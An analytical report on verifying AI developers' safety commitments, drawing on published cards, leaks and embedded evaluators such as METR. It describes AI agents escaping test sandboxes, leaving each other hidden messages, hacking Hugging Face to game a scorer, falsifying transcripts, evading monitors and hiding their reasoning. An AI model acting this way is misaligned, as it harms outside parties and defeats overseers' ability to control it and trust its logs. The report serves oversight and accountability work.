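Wang and her colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept their White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator if it had published enough to show that it met it. The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

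The 16 companies averaged 17% on weight security, together earning about eight of 48 possible points. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

These figures measure public disclosure, not security. A company would score zero if it never described its excellent protections, and could earn a point by publishing a convincing account of a badly run insider-threat programme. The companies had promised to publish this information only under a separate commitment on public reporting. Some did little model development, so a promise to protect weights had little relevance to their business. Wang and colleagues still have good reason to conclude that public commitments should come with disclosures that others can verify.

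The study also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. Saunders had testified three months before the cut-off date, but his account could not lower OpenAI's score. The scores and the leaks are therefore almost separate evidence. A low score shows that a company has given the public little reason for confidence in its security, but only inside information could show whether that security is poor.

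### Secrecy and outside checks

Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since an attacker could use a full list of defences to work out what is missing. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its public roadmap, and it described its planned ASL-3 controls only in general terms for the same reason.

That argument does not justify withholding everything. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic named controls including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or their finances. An attacker would learn very little from the date of the last independent audit, for example. The number of employees who can access the weights is a harder case, because outsiders would learn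 how much Anthropic's 2025 amendment mattered, but a foreign intelligence service would also learn how many people were worth approaching.

A trusted assessor could examine the details that the public cannot see and publish only a verdict, such as that a company met RAND's SL3 for a particular model on a given date. If the company failed, the assessor could give it time to fix the problem before announcing the result. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic already planned independent validation and testing by outside experts, but it promised to share the findings only with management.

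An assessor's files would describe the weaknesses of several companies, which would make the assessor an attractive target. A passing result could also go out of date within months, and a company that chose and paid its assessor might get a gentler review. These risks are reasons to restrict what the assessor keeps, repeat the tests and protect its independence, but not a strong reason to prevent the check, especially at Anthropic. The company already shares its unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee, and if thousands of staff can see the security goals, one carefully vetted assessor adds little danger.

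Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. The proposal is meant to cover the evaluators' funding, the access they need and ways to protect their independence. In describing this goal, Anthropic does not specify whether that access would extend to the security of its model weights.

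## Safety test results and the time allowed for tests

Developers publish more about their safety tests than about how they guard model weights. With a major release, they usually publish a system card or model card, which reports how the model did in testing. Leaks have added some of what the cards leave out, mainly how long testers had and what worried them. The leaks have rarely included scores, and the clearest case of a model failing to meet a numerical limit set by its developer came from a card the developer published.

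### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed its tests for catastrophic risks in GPT-4o, its new flagship model, in a single week. The article cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

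OpenAI largely confirmed the timetable. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, agreed that they took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued.

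The week was only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to the model between early March and late June 2024. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch, though with versions at different stages of training, and they continued for more than a month afterward. The two accounts are compatible because the red-teamers were looking for many kinds of problems, while the squeezed week was for OpenAI's formal check on whether GPT-4o had crossed a threshold for catastrophic risk.

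The schedule did not clearly break a commitment. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would red-team major releases, and it red-teamed GPT-4o. The Post did not report any minimum testing time in OpenAI's framework, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. They objected that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date first, leaving very little time to examine any alarming result. The fallback plan reduced that danger if executives would have been willing to use it.

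Held also told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for tests in future. The promise was vague, but outsiders could compare it with later reports.

### The 2025 report of shorter testing

Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper's eight sources also described the tests as less thorough. Both staff and outside groups had less time to test. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time.

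If this is right, OpenAI gave some later models no more testing time than GPT-4o, despite Held's assurance. But a few days for one group of testers may have been part of a longer programme, as the compressed week of testing was in 2024. The six months spent on GPT-4 is also a doubtful baseline, because OpenAI tested that model before it had a safety framework and never promised to spend as long on every model. A company can also automate tests that once took people weeks.

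The claim that testing had become less thorough is more serious than the claim about the number of days, but it is harder to check. Checking it would require a list of the tests OpenAI ran on each model and how much effort it put into them. Eight people could agree that they felt rushed without having seen such a list.

### GPT-4o and the persuasion limit

In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after GPT-4o's launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit on persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published the analysis.

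OpenAI had published its own persuasion result the month before, when it rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk. DT Next, an Indian news site, gives some of the figures. OpenAI compared how much AI articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics with how much articles by professional writers did. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its spoken conversations had 65%.

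Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could release a model rated medium but not one rated high. "Above an internal limit" could therefore mean that GPT-4o had moved from low to medium, a rating that OpenAI disclosed and that allowed the release. It could also mean that the model had reached high, in which case OpenAI should have withheld it until safeguards lowered the rating. The published rating fits the first meaning, but the analysis could have used different data.

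The score alone might not have settled this, because GPT-4o was more persuasive than professionals in three of the 12 comparisons but not on average. An outsider would also need to know which calculation OpenAI's limit referred to.

OpenAI dropped this limit in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. So a leak of the same result for a newer model would probably not show a breach.

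### Anthropic's exposed draft

The persuasion report was an insider account, but in March 2026 a document about an unreleased model's abilities became public by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website. The system made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. After Fortune alerted it, Anthropic closed the gap and blamed "human error".

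Most of the files seem to have been discarded images, banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Nolan quoted more of the draft in a companion article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). According to the draft, Mythos got "dramatically higher scores" on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Anthropic expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give defenders access to Mythos first.

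Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a small group of customers, and called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication". The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the post circulated, identical except for the model's name. This supports Anthropic's description and suggests that the company was still choosing between Mythos and Capybara.

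The exposure of Anthropic's draft counts against the hypothesis that test results stay hidden, because the public learned the broad outcome of dangerous-capability tests before Anthropic meant to announce it. But Anthropic had written the draft for the public, and the passages that Fortune quoted do not name the tests or give scores. The exposure also did not reveal that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment. In April, as it had planned in the draft, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to give defenders time to strengthen their systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026).

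A leaked draft can show what a developer believed by a certain date, even when it cannot be used to check the tests behind that belief. If Anthropic had released Mythos widely and then said the model's hacking ability was a surprise, the draft would have been more damaging, because it showed that the company had predicted the problem in March.

The leak was also limited because the system that failed was website software, which holds announcements and pictures. Companies normally keep test logs elsewhere. The same mistake in a system that stored evaluation results could have exposed far more.

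### Tens of thousands of incidents

In a September 2026 leak, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the two companies' models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for testing), hijacked websites and tried to get around the software monitoring them. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

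The total included events from both internal tests and the real world, and both failed and successful attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. Axios gave no separate figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Working out how often models misbehave requires the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Axios's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Suppose there were 30,000 incidents, all in tests. That would suggest misbehaviour was routine if there were 300,000 runs (one in ten), but uncommon if there were three million (one in a hundred).

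That week, Anthropic published one such rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Axios's account of the card. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. At that rate, two million such runs would produce 30,000 attempts, but the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, where most tasks have a permitted solution. It also covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

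The leaked total combines incidents from adversarial tests and real use, so dividing it by a single number of runs would not give a useful rate. The companies would have to report the incidents and the number of runs separately for each setting. They would also have to report how thoroughly they looked for incidents. A developer that doubled its testing would find roughly twice as many incidents even if its models behaved no worse, so a high count can be a sign of careful monitoring.

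However, the rate matters less for incidents that harm outsiders, because millions of successful runs don't reduce the harm to the people affected. In the days before the Axios report, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which is stronger evidence of a serious problem than the leaked total.

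Outsiders still could not conclude from the total that either company had broken a commitment. They would need to know which incidents counted as failures under a particular rule, such as a requirement to contain a model during testing.

### xAI's honesty threshold

None of the three disputes that Gallagher describes for the Midas Project required a leak. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, and its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a score of 71.9%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the conflict, and The Information then reported it using the documents xAI had published.

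MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes in that role but no when asked neutrally, the test records a lie.

xAI's defence, that the model was meant for coding, sits badly with its own model card. There the company explained that it had run the test because people could also use the model for general chat. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that the criterion had no exception for particular uses. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act as agents, as coding models do. On any plain reading, xAI broke its own rule.

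The breached threshold was the easiest to check in these disputes, but it was a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. The AI Lab Watch post argues that lying on request, which is roughly what MASK measures, has almost nothing to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and that a model might recognise the zoo question as a test. It also calls a 50% limit far too lenient. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed with 49%, according to Gallagher.

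xAI kept the limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote in December to comply with California's SB 53. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the number is gone. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, in "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". If another model scored 71.9%, outsiders could no longer show a breach by comparing two published figures. They would need to see how xAI had reached its judgment.

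### GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had left out required safeguards against misalignment. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" for the model's high cybersecurity rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that leaving out the misalignment safeguards violated SB 53.

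OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework's "ambiguous" wording as covering only models with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

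Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, its defence depends on the model having lacked autonomy. A leak could help check this. If internal documents showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had done well on the indirect tests, or that some of the experts had disagreed, the defence would look much weaker. No such material has come out. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time for its internal use of models.

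Google released its improved Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026 without publishing a new safety evaluation. A week later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported some results from a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below Google's early-warning level for weapons information, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It had passed that level in cybersecurity, but not the higher level at which Google considers a capability critical. On a set of AI research tasks, it scored 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro.

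The card gives more detail than any of the leaks, which weakens the charge that Google skipped the evaluation. It doesn't settle the matter, because it gives no dates for the tests. If Google finished them before 12 February, it kept its promise to evaluate and only published late. Otherwise, people were using the new mode before Google knew the results.

The card also doesn't make clear which model Deep Think was running on. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, first thought the improvement came from the software around the model, but later thought the jump in scores made more sense if Deep Think had been using Gemini 3.1. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so its spokesperson's first answer, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, may have been loosely true either way.

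### Scores, methods and limits

To check whether a developer was right to release a model, an outsider needs to know the test score, how the developer obtained it, and what limit applied. The table compares the leaks with the two cards that reported test scores.

| Disclosure | Score | Test method | Limit to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak: GPT-4o's week of testing, 2024 | None | Little detail | None |
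| Leak: GPT-4o's persuasion analysis, 2024 | Only that it was above the limit | None | Mentioned, without a figure |
| Leak: OpenAI's shorter testing, 2025 | None | None | None |
| Leak: Claude Mythos draft, 2026 | Only "dramatically higher" | Subjects of the tests | None |
| Leak: incident total, 2026 | A count without a rate | Little detail | None |
| Published: Grok Code Fast 1 card, 2025 | 71.9% | Public test | 50%, in xAI's framework |
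| Published: Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 2026 | Several | Some named tests | Described, mostly without figures |

News about tests leaks fairly often, so the hypothesis that test results do not leak is too broad. The developers confirmed both GPT-4o's schedule and the Mythos draft. But a narrower version of the hypothesis holds, because none of these leaks revealed a score, a method and a limit together. The detailed failure rates from Meta's internal chatbot tests became public through New Mexico's lawsuit rather than a leak.

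Schedules and worries are easier to leak than test scores. An employee can tell a reporter in one sentence that the tests took a week, and the reporter can ask the company whether that is true. A score needs a good deal of explanation, and an employee who feels rushed may never have seen the final figures.

Most developers define their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. If someone leaked every score behind a release decision at such a company, readers could see whether it had hidden bad results, but they might still disagree about whether it had crossed its own threshold.

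## Internal use of models and release approvals

Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they rarely learn who decided, based on its test results, that it was ready. Some internal models are never released, and outsiders may not know an internal model exists until its developer credits it with an achievement. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI published ten mathematical results that it attributed to an internal model called Astra, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Announcements like this show what a model can do, but seldom who let staff use it or on what conditions.

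### What the frameworks promise

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Below Critical, the duty begins only with deployment, so OpenAI is fairly free in how it trains and tests a research model.

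The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this version's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the framework says little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It then records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. A leaked record would be unusually useful because outsiders could check whether any of those conditions had since occurred.

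OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but the company's leaders make the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the 2025 framework. In an update for that year's Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that a board committee oversees major releases and can delay them. Because the leaders can reject the group's advice, a leaked memo in which the group opposed a release would be embarrassing but would not show a breach. A leak indicating that the group had never reviewed the model would be much stronger evidence of one.

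Anthropic's October 2024 policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published the "external-facing version" of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that staff have a different one.

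### The companies' own answers

The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai how they controlled internal use of their models, including how much safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. One company said it had no formal requirements. Another said it required the same effort as for a public release.

OpenAI wrote its own answer instead of choosing one of the options. It described what its framework requires at the Critical level, said that none of its models had reached that level, and said it expected to update the framework before any did. The answer did not explain what testing OpenAI required for its existing models. When the institute asked which safeguards OpenAI applied to internal use, such as logging or restricted access, the company referred to the same answer.

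OpenAI's expectation about updating the framework turned out to be wrong. On 18 August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it still had to revise the framework. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity under the existing version. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had only stated an expectation. By the time of the announcement, it had already tightened security and monitoring for work on Astra. Anyone could follow this from the company's public statements.

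The survey also asked when outside safety tests took place. One company had completed them before broad internal deployment and another only afterwards. Before such deployment, a third had completed the tests for hacking, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and a model's awareness of its situation.

Some of the answers on safeguards were specific enough for an insider to contradict. Two companies said they restricted access to "helpful-only" models, versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. One of them also said it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. A leaked retention setting of seven days would show this answer was false. Another company replied that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach", which is too vague for a leaked document to disprove.

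### GPT-4's features and the India release

At OpenAI, even the board once had trouble finding out what safety reviewers had approved. In 2022, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety panel reviewed new models and features. At a meeting that December, Altman assured the board that the panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documentation.

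Toner learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to Farrow and Marantz's investigation in the New Yorker. One let users adapt the model to particular tasks, and the other turned it into a personal assistant. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, similarly reports that Altman told the board the panel had approved three enhancements, but Toner found it had approved only one.

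An employee took another board member, Tasha McCauley, aside as she left the December meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the New Yorker that it was "kind of completely ignored".

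In Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The two accounts differ about the product, and a test may reach fewer people than a release, but in both, Microsoft went ahead without the review. The panel's dated records would probably resolve the difference.

### The message about GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman apparently told Mira Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, citing Jason Kwon, then general counsel. Murati checked with Kwon on Slack, and he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

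The New Yorker found the exchange in memos that Ilya Sutskever sent to fellow board members that autumn. He and his colleagues had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory notes. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

Kwon's message is good evidence that he had not given the advice Altman attributed to him. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, because Kwon did not write that the model needed approval, and his message does not show whether the panel later reviewed it. If GPT-4 Turbo was very similar to a model the panel had already examined, OpenAI's reply could be a fair comment on the danger to the public, but it would still be a poor answer to the charge that Altman had misquoted the company's top lawyer on a safety question.

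None of these episodes broke a safety framework, since OpenAI had not yet published one. The New Yorker notes that the lapses over GPT-4 and India caused no security crisis. But today's approval rules still depend on the people with the final say hearing accurately what the reviewers decided, which did not happen in 2022. Toner found out by asking for paperwork and McCauley because an employee happened to speak up, and neither route is open to outsiders.

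### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a failure inside OpenAI became public because it harmed another company. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself but did not know whose model the attack used.

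OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on the company's network on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reports that the two companies apparently had not been in touch before then. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that OpenAI later described as a research prototype for internal use only.

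The public therefore learned the main facts without a leak. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, suggests that OpenAI probably felt forced to come forward because Hugging Face had already gone public, and the dates are consistent with that. But OpenAI's own systems alerted it, so it would probably have discovered the escape even if Hugging Face had said nothing. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would then have told the public.

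OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April. Anthropic had not noticed at the time, so its employees could not have leaked the incidents then.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, along with signs that agents were exchanging messages when they should have been working separately. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*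 (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report.

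Leaks added some details. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes a Reuters report in which three people described notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. One of the sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the Hugging Face attack.

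Researchers then examined the activity and found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI's August timeline had no entry for Hugging Face before 10 July. A model that affects systems outside the company can leave evidence that the developer does not control.

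It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its framework. The framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level, so the research prototype did not have the rating. But OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and the prototype did something close to that. A dated internal assessment could show whether OpenAI had good reasons for not rating the prototype Critical or did not assess it in time.

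OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders could test this rule with only two timestamps from a leaked log, one for when staff received the alert and one for when they paused the run. OpenAI's newer *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, during which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

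### How long each disclosure took

The India release was the first of the older episodes to become public, when Daniel Kokotajlo described it to the New York Times in June 2024. The book excerpt followed in spring 2025 and the New Yorker article in April 2026. The table gives the approximate delay for each disclosure, counting from the latest likely date when the exact date is unknown.

| Event | Date of event | Date public | Delay | How it came out |
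|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's India release without the required review | By December 2022 | June 2024 | At least 18 months | Named former employee |
| Altman's assurance to the board about GPT-4 | December 2022 | Spring 2025 | About 27 months | Insider accounts in a book |
| Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo | By mid-November 2023 | April 2026, in his own words | At least 28 months | Memos shown to reporters |
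| Early signs of agents escaping at OpenAI | Late May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 3 months | OpenAI's report |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days | The victim, then OpenAI |

The break-in became public quickly because the victim had its own monitoring and its own users to warn. A missing approval leaves no such trace outside the company, so the public learns about it only when someone who knows about it talks.

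OpenAI's exit agreements made that wait longer. One bound Hilton until May 2024, though Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Sutskever, who was secretive for other reasons, sent his memos as disappearing messages, and a board member who received them recalled that Sutskever was "terrified". Some of the material was photographed with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. Evidence that people handle this carefully can easily stay private for years or be lost.

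### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, staff were talking to reporters about their companies' unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it.

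Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that staff had these doubts.

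The report shows that serious doubts exist at both companies. It had far more sources than the Washington Post's article on GPT-4o's testing, and some of the concern is on the public record. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The letter was about the speed of development, so employees could sign it without thinking that a particular model was unfit for release.

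It is much less clear how common the doubts are. "Many" employees could mean a few dozen or most of the research staff, and Mills did not break the sources down by company. Worried employees also have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones. But OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before in a dispute over sensitive information, which may have discouraged others from talking.

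Staff doubts about unreleased models do not reveal what the companies decided, and they are not evidence that executives overrode a safety objection. Executives may share these doubts and may be holding the models back because of them. To judge the decisions, outsiders would need to know which of these models staff were already using, who approved that use, and what the safety reviewers advised.

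Most of what the public knows about such decisions comes from the companies. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents, and Anthropic volunteered the training delay in its reply to Axios. Companies can choose to publicise only the occasions when they held back.

If companies kept their most capable models internal, this would be even harder. When a company releases a model publicly, outsiders at least know that someone approved it, and they usually get a system card. Without a release, they would depend much more on promises such as Anthropic's 30-day rule for disclosing risks from internal models.

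## What evaluators with inside access found

In 2026 a few outsiders examined internal models and records without waiting for a release or a leak. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI and then spent eleven weeks studying research data at Anthropic. METR produced counts, dates and estimates, which insiders have seldom given reporters. But each company could remove non-public evidence from what METR published.

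### The terms of access

METR had much weaker rights in its early work with developers. It later asked people not to describe its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

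That report did not need the companies' approval, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. Until a company had approved the use of any such information, it could also leave the pilot without METR revealing that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in October, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

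OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR did most of the work described below before the two companies announced these arrangements.

### What 1,200 agents were doing

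OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, eight days after disclosing that its models were responsible. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand, mostly about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they worked together.

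OpenAI had been running a hacking test in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a system that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

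The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags themselves. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check into the test, and the flags would have passed.

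Some agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent had disguised one command as another. The cases it found were small and easy to spot. They still matter to anyone checking a developer's promises against its logs, because an authentic leaked log could contain false entries written by a model.

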